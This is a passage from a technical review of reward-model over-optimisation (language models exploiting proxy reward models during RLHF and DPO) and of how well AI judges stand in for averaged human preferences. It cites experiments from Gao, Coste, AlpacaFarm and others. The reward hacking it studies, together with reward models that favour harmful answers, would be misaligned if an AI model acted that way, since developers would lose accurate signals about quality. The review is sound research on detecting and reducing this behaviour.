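where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If σ is 1, the KL part of the limit is about 1.41d, so α = 1 in the example above would be around 70% of the maximum. The data part grows extremely slowly. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 2,000 comparisons to 200,000 would raise the limit only from 4.1σ to 5.1σ. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

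Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their law explained 97–99% of the variation and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. Their theory explains why the true score rises and then levels off when the data run out, but not why it falls in the 2022 curves. That fall depends on how a particular proxy goes wrong.

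### Ensembles, label noise and retraining

Since the decline comes from errors in the proxy, one remedy is to train several proxies and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues tested this with open models. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, most of their proxies had 44 million, and their oracle was the 7-billion-parameter reward model released with *AlpacaFarm* (2023). They trained five proxies on the same data, with different random seeds, and combined the scores R₁ to R₅ in three ways:

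- Mean optimisation uses the average score.
- Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, so a single proxy cannot make a bad answer look good.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores.

They also ran everything with clean labels and again with 25% of labels flipped. The label noise mattered for measuring over-optimisation as well as for realism. With single proxies, they reproduced the general shape of the 2022 results, but under best-of-n they found the decline hard to see without label noise. They could only go up to n = 12,500, and in the worked example above the score at that point is less than 3% below its peak.

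Under best-of-n, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods showed no over-optimisation with clean or noisy labels. The plain average over-optimised when labels were noisy, because one proxy's inflated score can still raise the average. All three ensemble methods improved the final gold score over a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Those percentages make the gains sound larger than they are, because a reward score has no natural zero. Under the same oracle, the ensembles beat the single proxies in about 58% of best-of-n comparisons with noisy labels, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than "75%" suggests.

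With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. This fits the 2022 finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, since a large enough penalty stops the model before the decline but also before much of the gain.

Later tests were less favourable to ensembles. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a full ensemble did not prevent over-optimisation when each reward model made one pass through the training data, and that at least three passes were necessary. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) pairs a gold model based on Llama 3 8B with a much smaller proxy. In that setup, worst-case optimisation over-optimised just as ordinary PPO did,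 and only the paper's own method kept improving on both the proxy and gold scores. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival method well, so this result doesn't overturn the earlier one, but ensembles clearly don't prevent over-optimisation in every setting.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the final score is

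$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \log k)$$

The benefit of k rounds over a single round is βd log k, so each extra round adds less than the one before. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with the AlpacaFarm oracle, mostly using eight random seeds per method. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the gains diminished after the third for most methods, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

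This agrees with the formula only in outline. The formula assumes that each new proxy is as easy to exploit as the last, but Wolf and colleagues found that the proxies became more robust, especially when trained on the comparisons from all the rounds so far. Restarting from the original language model each round was also safer, because models that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

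### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can be over-optimised even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a public dataset of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same implicit scores. For each method they tried seven strengths of regularisation and measured win rates against the dataset's own summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

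Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak regularisation, models often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The results therefore confirm that the true score rises and then falls, but they don't show which formula describes it.

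The probable cause is that the DPO loss does not determine how much total probability the compared answers receive. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the starting model gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain one label for the first over the second and one for the reverse. The loss is lowest when the trained model also gives those two answers equal probability. They could get 50% each, or they could get 1% each, with the other 98% going to the third answer, which appears in no comparison. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial problem and saw probability move to such unseen answers.

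GPT-4 judged the results of this experiment but did not supply the labels, so it was not an oracle in the strict sense. Some of the decline could reflect a growing disagreement between GPT-4 and the original labellers. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) removes this ambiguity by using one gold reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, both to supply the labels and to judge the results. Any fall in the gold score then means that the outputs got worse by the same standard used to label the data.

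### Proxies that write their verdicts

Raychev and colleagues extended the gold-model design to generative reward models in their 2026 study of creative writing. Throughout training, the proxy compared new pairs of stories, and the researchers used its preferences to train the language model with DPO. Every ten steps, they scored the language model with both the proxy and the gold evaluator.

One run shows over-optimisation clearly. Between steps 320 and 460, a 4-billion-parameter language model trained under a reasoning proxy of the same size rose from 1808 to 1972 in the proxy's ratings, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, but a gap of about 300 points on the gold scale means the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one.

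Model size had a large effect. Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to the average of each run's five best gold ratings. For proxies that give their verdict immediately, doubling the language model's size was associated with a gain of 176 points and doubling the proxy's size with a gain of 136, equivalent to win rates of about 73% and 69%. The formula explains 95% of the variation, but it deserves less confidence than the best-of-n curve because it has six coefficients fitted to only 16 configurations, and they did not test it on new data.

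Their results are harder to reconcile with the 2022 finding on language model size. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy, the two smallest language models reached their best gold rating near the end of training, while the 4-billion model peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion model at around step 130. Larger models may thus exploit a proxy sooner, at least in training steps. Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues could not, because their surviving KL records had been smoothed and include impossible negative values, so they claim no scaling law in KL.

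There is evidence that a proxy's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it resists over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues suggested that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust, and found weak support for this. In the 2026 study, a reasoning proxy saved after 250 training steps agreed with the oracle on 79.2% of held-out pairs and one saved after 300 steps on 82.3%, yet training against the less accurate proxy produced the better language model. Among Coste and colleagues' single proxies, training against the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to over-optimisation, while training against others with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small, but a developer would have had no other basis for choosing between those proxies.

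### Whose score is falling

Raychev and colleagues call their gold evaluator a "learned anchor" and say they have not shown that it measures human writing quality. The same caution applies to every curve here, including the original ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any over-optimisation caused by a mismatch between the labels and what people want.

An example from their appendix shows how this could matter. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55. Because the experiment treats the gold score as the true score, it counts the pothole answer as an improvement.

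A proxy that learns from the oracle's labels can also learn the oracle's mistakes. Optimisation could then keep raising the gold score after people had begun to find the answers worse, so human ratings would peak before the gold score does. A proxy trained on human labels might also fail in different ways and give a curve of a different shape, which is why *AlpacaFarm* compared over-optimisation under simulated and human labels. Gold scores alone cannot show whether either of these happens.

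## Comparing the judge with averaged human judgements

An oracle trained on human comparisons summarises the opinions of many people, who often disagree. To measure how closely the oracle matches human preference, an experimenter first has to choose a summary of those opinions to compare it with. The usual choice is averaged human judgement, the share of a stated group who prefer one answer to another.

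### What single labels reveal about a group

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, define the target for a judge as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one answer to the other. Call this share s. Most datasets show each pair to one person, whose label l is 1 with probability s. If the judge outputs p, its expected squared error on that label is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - l)^2\big] = (p - s)^2 + s(1 - s)$$

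The last term doesn't depend on the judge, so the error is smallest when p = s. The log loss that Zhang and Ranganath used is also smallest there. With enough data and capacity, a classifier therefore learns the share s even when each pair has only one label.

The "group" is the people who made the labels, each weighted by how many they made. If one annotator supplied half the labels, her opinions make up half the average.

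The share of people who prefer an answer, s, differs both from a majority vote, which gives the same verdict at 60% as at 95%, and from any one person's view, which may be a firm preference for the less popular answer. At s = 0.6, a judge that outputs 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24 on a random person's label, compared with 0.40 for always giving the majority verdict and 0.48 for copying another random person's verdict. Li and colleagues argue more generally that any yes-or-no verdict scores worse than the true share wherever opinion is divided.

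Another experiment compared two ways of using 50,000 labels. One version of the judge was trained on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, using supervised fine-tuning, and the other on 50,000 pairs with one label each, using reinforcement learning. Starting from Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, the single-label version had a mean squared error of 0.076 against the shares in test panels of ten, compared with 0.097 for the ten-label version. The training algorithm changed along with the data, so the wider spread of pairs may not explain all of the improvement. The annotators were simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labelled the pairs while playing randomly chosen personas. On PandaLM, a dataset with human labels, the fine-tuned model agreed with people 73% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did.

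A judge can choose the answer that most people prefer and still misestimate the share of people who prefer it. Before any fine-tuning, the Gemma model's probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.116. Dividing its log-odds by a temperature fitted to held-out labels reduced this error to 0.084, while its agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7%. Zhang and Ranganath's sharpening uses the same formula, but they did not fit the temperature to human labels.

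A judge is calibrated if, among all the pairs to which it gives a probability of 0.6, people choose the favoured answer 60% of the time. This is a weaker property than matching the share of people who prefer that answer in each pair. If the answers come in random order, a judge that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated but gives no information about which answer people prefer.

### The error in a panel's average

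To check the judge's estimate for a pair, an experimenter has to ask several people about that pair. Their average judgement is also an estimate, with a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n) for n independent raters.

| Raters | Standard error at s = 0.6 | Chance that most of the panel picks the less popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 32% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2% |

Most public datasets have panels as small as those at the top of this table, or smaller. Among the datasets used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), MultiPref averages 4 human labels per pair, HelpSteer2 averages 3.5, and a set of Reddit summaries averages about 7.6. Panels this small can be used to measure a judge's average error over thousands of pairs, but they give little information about any one pair.

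Panel averages also make a good judge look worse than it is. Even a judge that predicted every share exactly would have a mean squared error of s(1 − s)/n against them, where s is the true share and n is the panel size. For panels of ten, this is at most 0.025, so noise in the panels could account for up to a third of the 0.076 that Li and colleagues measured.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

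Disagreement among people also limits how often any judge can match a single person's label. Suppose two people chosen at random agree on 66% of pairs, about the rate reported for AlpacaFarm. For each pair, let m, which lies between 0.5 and 1, be the share of people who prefer the more popular answer. A judge does best by always choosing that answer, and it then matches a random person's label with probability m. The ceiling on its accuracy is therefore the average of m across pairs. Two random people agree on a given pair with probability m² + (1 − m)², which averages 0.66 across pairs.

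The ceiling cannot be lower than the agreement rate, because

$$m - \big[m^2 + (1 - m)^2\big] = (2m - 1)(1 - m) \ge 0$$

The judge's agreement with individual human labels is 66% if people are unanimous about 32% of the pairs and evenly split over the other 68%. The judge then matches every label in the unanimous pairs and half of those in the other pairs, which gives 0.32 + 0.34 = 0.66.

For the upper end, rewrite the agreement probability as ½ + 2(m − ½)². The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so if m̄ is the average of m,

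$$0.66 \ge \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\big(\bar m - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \bar m \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.78$$

The ceiling reaches 78% if every pair divides people 78 to 22. The same reasoning gives a range for any other rate of agreement.

| Two people agree on | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 66% | 66% | 78% |
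| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |

The 68.8% accuracy of Zhang and Ranganath's judge is hard to interpret without knowing the highest accuracy possible. If every pair divided people 78 to 22, a judge with this accuracy would be choosing the more popular answer 83% of the time and could clearly improve. If most pairs were either unanimous or evenly split, 68.8% could be close to the maximum.

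The 66% agreement rate from one dataset cannot be assumed to hold for another, because agreement depends on the annotators, their instructions and how similar the answers are. However, the calculation can be reversed to find the minimum agreement rate, which is ½ + 2(α − ½)² for an accuracy of α against single labels. The Gemini Pro oracle's 75.5% accuracy on helpfulness implies that people would agree on at least 63% of those pairs. A model that scores 92% on RewardBench would need at least 85% agreement if each label came from one person, so the benchmark's pairs must be much less contentious.

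The ceiling can change when the labels come from a panel's majority. If every pair divides people 78 to 22, the ceiling rises to 93% with a five-person panel, because that is how often its majority picks the more popular answer. If the disagreement comes entirely from evenly split pairs, the ceiling stays at 66% for any panel with an odd number of members. An experimenter with several labels per pair can therefore find out whether better labels would help. The LitBench evaluator's 79% was measured against vote counts, so the limits for single labels don't apply to it.

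### What the average hides

If 60% of human labels favour the first of two answers, the people who gave them may be split or undecided. In a split group, 60% of people firmly prefer the first answer and 40% firmly prefer the second. In an undecided group, everybody would choose the first answer six times out of ten. Two different people agree 52% of the time in either group, so telling the groups apart requires asking the same person twice. People with firm preferences repeat their choice, while undecided people do so only 52% of the time. The difference matters to a developer because an assistant that learned each user's taste could please everyone in the split group but would gain nothing in the undecided one.

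Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. They prove that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on labels with hidden context, ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

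$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of possible answers. The Borda count is the average preference used earlier to calculate SFT's win rate when the starting model gives every answer equally often. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a model that can assign any score to any answer.

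A Borda count reflects how many people prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students, so training on their preferences makes the assistant mention the grants less. Suppose that reading about the grants makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit and the other 20% better off by 10. Mentioning the grants then gives an average benefit of 1.2 units per user, even though 80% of users would prefer an answer without them.

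Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The exception is when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer's value. The Borda ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit.

One test of the theory used an artificial problem with answers numbered from 0 to 1. Everybody values an answer below 0.8 at its own number. Half the population values an answer of 0.8 or above at double its number and the other half values it at zero, so the average value of every answer is still its number. Working through the definition gives answer 1 a Borda count of 0.55, the same as answer 0.45, even though answer 0.45 has less than half the average value. The trained reward model's scores closely followed the Borda counts.

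Averages can also form cycles. Suppose three groups of equal size rank answers a, b and c as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer a to b, groups 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and groups 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, and the majorities form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. A pairwise judge can represent this cycle by giving each majority preference a probability of 2/3, but a model that gives each option a single score can't, because a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and so predicts 50% for every pair.

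No fixed answer is best here. A model that always gives *a* wins 67% of the time against one that always gives *b*, and 33% of the time against one that always gives *c*. Zhang and Ranganath discuss an alternative training method in which the comparison model also adapts to win. In this example, two such models reach a stalemate when both give each answer a third of the time.

Pooled preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when they contain no cycle. Suppose half the population prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each, and the other half is indifferent among all three. Each half fits the model exactly, with probabilities of 0.988 and 0.5 for preferring A to C. The pooled probabilities are 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.744 for A over C, but under the model the first two would imply 0.845 for A over C. A gold reward model fitted to this population therefore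 cannot match all three.

### Judges and divided opinion

Some disagreement comes from differences of taste that a judge could in principle learn. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs that divided annotators in two datasets, and found that they differed over length, formatting and whether a refusal was appropriate. Reward models are known to favour long answers because annotators do so on average, but individuals often disagree about the right length. An oracle fitted to the average learns a general preference for length and loses that disagreement.

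*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed human data, with 31,250 ratings and preferences for answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Twenty-five people judged each example. Language models, reward models and prompted judges all matched human ratings less well when annotators' personal preferences differed, even among answers of similar overall quality. An oracle judge is also most useful for open-ended requests, since an experimenter can often check the answer to a mathematics problem directly.

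Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, one of the datasets that Zhang and Ranganath used, contain another kind of disagreement, because some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, and both together, then tested them with prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. Each prompt came with a safe answer and a harmful one.

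| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

If an experimenter used the combined model as an oracle, the harmful answer would be the correct one for a quarter of these prompts.

A judge can preserve more of the disagreement by outputting a distribution of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on the combined labels. When they ranked answers by a pessimistic estimate, the lowest 1% of the distribution, the harmful answer ranked higher for 13.4% of the prompts instead of 32.1%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also learns a distribution, which had several peaks more often for answers on which human raters disagreed. This is evidence that a model can identify a divisive answer, though it doesn't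 show that the model can predict which raters would take each side.

Another approach is to combine several simple judges. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* trained mixtures of eight reward models, each of which always votes for the answer it scores higher. The mixture's vote share matched the share of human labels better than any single reward model's verdict did. Some improvement was expected, because a single verdict has a squared error of at least 0.16 when people are split 60 to 40. More interestingly, a mixture can represent preferences that no single score can. For example, three reward models that rank the answers as abc, bca and cab reproduce the cycle above exactly.

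Other methods try to model individuals. *PEBS* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on pooled labels fits an average rater who may not match any actual annotator, and can predict individuals poorly even when its overall accuracy is high. The paper's method estimates how each person uses the rating scale, pulling the estimates towards the group's average when there is little data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) tries to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples, without retraining the model. It concludes that this is impossible with yes-or-no labels and proposes adding response times.

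That conclusion is too broad. Their proof covers a simplified transformer with a single linear attention layer, which cannot undo the nonlinear relationship between a person's preferences and their choices. Under the paper's assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on the same person's labels would recover the preferences, given enough varied comparisons. Response times may still reduce the number of labels needed, although they did not help Kaufmann and colleagues with human comparisons of chatbot answers.

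### When aggregate agreement is misleading

A model can reproduce a group's totals without reproducing its members' choices. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha et al., 2026) tests this with conjoint experiments, surveys in which people choose between profiles with randomly varied attributes, such as two immigrants who differ in profession, education and country of origin. It repeats six published political science studies, with 13 set-ups in all, using five language models. Each simulated respondent received the demographic details of a real one and the same profiles to choose from.

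The results got worse as the tests became more detailed:

- All five models passed in all 13 set-ups when the test was how often each attribute appeared among the chosen profiles.
- Results were mixed for complete combinations of attributes, and every model failed in three of the six studies.
- The models often got the direction of an attribute's effect right, but frequently not its size. Effects within subgroups were less reliable still.
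- No model passed the test of matching individual respondents' choices in any set-up where the test was possible.

The perfect result on the first test is weak evidence because the test was easy to pass. The survey design largely determines how often each attribute appears, so even random choices would probably come close to the human totals. The pass mark was also generous. The main measure, the Hellinger distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1, and a model passed if the distance was reliably below 0.3. If one of two possible attributes appeared in 55% of the profiles that people chose and 70% of those that the simulated respondents chose, the distance would be only 0.11.

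The individual test, by contrast, may be too hard, because people might not repeat their own choices in such a survey. This would limit any model's score, just as disagreement limits a judge's accuracy. Hung and colleagues also avoided the most advanced models because of their cost. Even so, differences between models were often larger than the sampling error, so the choice of model could change a study's conclusions. Similarly, an oracle judge's average win rates could match people's even if its verdicts on particular pairs, which the trained models learn from, do not.

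*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another way in which good average agreement can mislead. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to two equally common kinds of pair. The true share is 0.7 for pairs of computer programs and 0.5 for pairs of poems. The judge is calibrated, because its errors cancel out. If an algorithm selects mostly uncertain pairs and 90% of those selected are poems, the true share among them is 0.52, but the judge still gives 0.6. This is a concern for any experiment on choosing which pairs to label, since the selection strategy changes which of the judge's errors matter.

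Du and colleagues correct for such errors by combining many cheap labels from a judge with a smaller set of trusted human labels. They model the judge's log-odds as the human log-odds plus a bias that depends on features of the pair, and estimate both parts together. Some pairs do little to separate the two parts, because a change in either would affect the labels in the same way. Their method chooses pairs that distinguish them, and prioritises errors that would most change the behaviour of a model trained on the resulting reward.

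They tested the method with 17 AI judges on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous models' answers. Each run used 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The method reduced the estimated loss from training on an imperfect reward by 29.1% compared with an otherwise identical method that ignored bias when choosing pairs. But it predicted human choices with 58.27% accuracy, against 58.21% for the other method. The estimated loss uses another reward model, fitted to earlier human votes, as the standard for human preference, so people might not notice the 29.1% improvement.

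The correction also depends on knowing what form the bias takes. In simulations, Du and colleagues learned this from earlier comparisons between the judge and people. When they had few such comparisons, their method did worse than the one that ignored bias. An experimenter who wants to correct an oracle with a small human sample may therefore need a fairly large sample to learn the form of its bias.

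### Whether to aim for the average

The best argument for averaged human judgement is that a win rate measures it when people are the judges. If an experiment is meant to measure how often a random person from some group would prefer one model's answers to another's, the share of people who prefer each answer is the right ground truth. These shares also preserve the difference between a narrow majority and a near-unanimous one, and they limit the influence of any single annotator. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise Borda count, but they also warn that giving more weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous, since the people with the most extreme views would then have the most influence.

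The main objection to averaging is that it requires a choice about whose preferences count, which experimenters rarely make deliberately. In the college example, recruiting more low-income students would change which answer counts as correct. Averaging can also treat mistakes as preferences. If 40% of annotators miss an error in a proof, the oracle gives the faulty proof a 40% chance of being better, even though a mathematician would give it no chance.

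The average seems a reasonable target for comparing training methods on everyday requests, as long as the experimenter states whose judgements it averages. It is a poor target for studying personalisation, minority views or conflicts between helpfulness and safety, because averaging removes the disagreement being studied. A better oracle for those questions would contain several judges, one for each group or criterion, and record which judge supplied each label. Picking the judge for each label at random, in proportion to group size, would preserve the average and let the experimenter measure how each group fared.

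## Testing whether results under the judge hold for people

An oracle can agree with people on which answer in a pair is better, or on how training methods rank. Experimenters usually report agreement on pairs, but a comparison of training methods depends on the ranking.

### Agreement on pairs and agreement on methods

Let w be a method's win rate over a fixed comparison model. Let e be the oracle's error about that method, meaning the win rate under the oracle minus the win rate with people. For two methods A and B,

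$$w_{\text{oracle}}(A) - w_{\text{oracle}}(B) = \big[w_{\text{people}}(A) - w_{\text{people}}(B)\big] + \big[e(A) - e(B)\big]$$

The oracle ranks A and B as people do unless its errors on the two methods differ by enough to reverse the real gap between them. An oracle that underrates every method by eight points therefore still ranks them all correctly.

High agreement on pairs doesn't guarantee the right ranking. Suppose people prefer A's answers to the comparison model's 52% of the time and B's 50% of the time. The oracle agrees with people about all of B's answers and 95% of A's, but its mistakes all turn wins for A into losses. Under the oracle, A's win rate falls to 47% while B's stays at 50%, so the oracle ranks B first even though it agrees with people on 97.5% of pairs.

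A judge that disagrees with people on many individual pairs can still rank methods correctly, because random errors, such as uniform label flips, narrow the gaps between win rates without changing their order.

Something like this may happen with real judges. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study, compares five language-model judges with human voters on 4,000 contests between nine systems. Agreement on individual contests was poor, with a median kappa of 0.217 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet two of the judges put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the voters did. Two others matched the voters on 30 pairs, and the last on only 21, where guessing would match 18 on average.

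All five judges ranked the systems about as well as they would have if their disagreements with the voters had been random. The disagreements may still have been systematic, because with only nine systems, a judge that consistently favours certain answers can rank them just as well. Such a bias may matter more in the next experiment.

### Running the experiment twice

The most direct test of an oracle is to run the whole experiment once with the oracle and once with people. In 2023, *AlpacaFarm* did this with LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, which was fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations and then used to sample pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Simulated annotators labelled the pairs and evaluated the trained models in one arm, and crowdworkers did both jobs in the other. Win rates in both arms are against Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on the same 805 test instructions.

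The simulator has 13 annotators: five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003. The prompts vary in format, examples and how many comparisons they request at once. The developers instructed GPT-4 to favour long answers in one prompt and short answers in another. They flipped 25% of the training labels but none of the evaluation verdicts. They also randomised the order of the two answers, because the simulated annotators tended to prefer whichever came first.

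The developers chose the 16 crowdworkers from 34 candidates by comparing the candidates' answers to 25 test questions with their own. They later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That person may well have been clicking at random, but using GPT-4 to screen the people who were supposed to test it makes the human judgements slightly less independent of GPT-4's. The final number of crowdworkers is unclear, since the paper's discussion of its limits mentions 13. Labelling the training pairs cost $3,000, and evaluating each model cost $242.

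The table gives win rates in per cent and gains over the starting model in percentage points. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n answers.

| Method | Win rate, simulated arm | Win rate, human arm | Gain, simulated arm | Gain, human arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.7 | 44.3 | | |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
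| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| SFT on preferred answers | 36.6 | 37.9 | −0.1 | −6.4 |

The four methods finish in the same order in both arms. *AlpacaFarm* reports a rank correlation of 0.98 across eleven methods, where 1 means an identical order. Its results table has both win rates for only ten systems, which do give 0.98. Four of the ten, including GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, are models that the developers evaluated but did not train. These four have win rates with people ranging from 7% to 70%, so almost any sensible judge would put them in roughly the right order.

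Without those four models, the correlation is 0.94 over six systems. Two of the six learned only from demonstrations, so their training was identical in both arms. The other four, which are the methods in the table, learned from simulated labels in one arm and human labels in the other. Two unrelated rankings of four methods would be identical one time in 24, so the result is good evidence that rankings transfer, but the sample is very small.

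That evidence doesn't cover DPO, which tied with PPO at 46.8% in the simulated arm but which the developers never evaluated with people. They also left out two methods that had done badly in development. So the best-known validation of simulated feedback doesn't test the comparison between PPO and DPO, even though many later experiments have used an oracle to compare them.

The sizes of the effects transferred less well than the order of the methods. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a gain, which is the difference between two win rates, has a standard error of about 2.4 points. PPO's gain was nearly the same in simulation and with people. Expert iteration seemed clearly useful in simulation, but its gain with people could easily be zero. SFT on preferred answers appeared harmless in simulation but made the model noticeably worse with people.

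The two mistakes in the ranking of all ten systems fit the formula for errors. With people as judges, the starting model scored 44.3% and a version trained on 52,000 demonstrations scored 40.7%. With the simulator, they scored 36.7% and 39.2%. The models were the same in both cases, so the reversal comes from the judges or from sampling error. The simulator's scores were lower than people's by 7.6 points for the starting model and 1.5 points for the other, and this 6.1-point difference was enough to reverse the starting model's 3.6-point lead with people.

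The simulator's other mistake was to put ChatGPT 14.6 points ahead of PPO, when people slightly preferred PPO, by 55.1% to 52.9%. The developers consider neither mistake serious, because they wouldn't expect a small LLaMA model to beat ChatGPT by much. But an error of that size would be serious in a comparison of two training methods, which often differ by only a few points.

### The effect of realistic noise

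A single GPT-4 prompt gave misleading results when *AlpacaFarm* used it for both training and evaluation, even though it agreed with people on individual pairs 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (66%). Win rates under the prompt kept rising with harder optimisation, whereas with human feedback they rose and then fell. The prompt also put best-of-1024 well ahead of PPO, but PPO came out ahead with human feedback.

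The noisy pool of 13 simulated annotators reproduced both human results, even though its flipped training labels agreed with people less often than the other simulator's labels did. An experimenter who chose between the two simulators by how often they agreed with people on pairs would have chosen the one that was worse at reproducing those results.

The developers measured how often an annotator's verdict differed from a majority vote of three others. The rate was 35% for people, 10% for GPT-4, 26% for the pool and 43% for the pool with flips. A proxy can learn GPT-4's consistent preferences fairly accurately, so it makes few mistakes for the language model to exploit. In further tests, the flips caused most of the over-optimisation. Without the flips, best-of-n kept improving with more samples, whether the labels came from the pool or from GPT-4 alone.

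The match with human behaviour is less impressive because the developers tuned the noise to produce it. They tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% as the lowest that led to over-optimisation. The simulator therefore reproduced an effect they already knew about. Someone studying an unfamiliar effect would need human data to know how much noise to add.

### Trained models and settings

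A method's rank can transfer to people even when the model it produced does not. *AlpacaFarm* also had people judge the PPO model trained on the pool's noisy labels. The model's win rate was 43%, about the same as the starting model's 44%. PPO's win rate with people was 50% when the training labels came from the single GPT-4 prompt, and 55% when they came from people.

The developers describe this as a trade-off, in which a more realistic simulator is better for comparing methods but worse for training models. Noise explains part of it, since it makes the proxy less accurate. But noise can't explain all of it, because the pool judged the same kind of PPO model to be ten points better than the starting model. Some of what the model learned evidently appealed to the pool but not to people.

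The best KL penalty did not transfer either. The developers settled on 0.02 for PPO with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. They attribute this difference to the scale of the proxy's scores. The flips may contribute, because they prevent any preference probability from rising above 75%, which leads the proxy to learn smaller score differences. The best stopping point was more stable, falling between 40 and 80 training steps with both kinds of label.

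All the fine-tuned models started from LLaMA 7B, and the instructions were simple requests without follow-up. *AlpacaFarm* also assumes that the oracle is much more capable than the models being trained, and acknowledges that this won't hold for anyone building a state-of-the-art model.

### A test with returning participants

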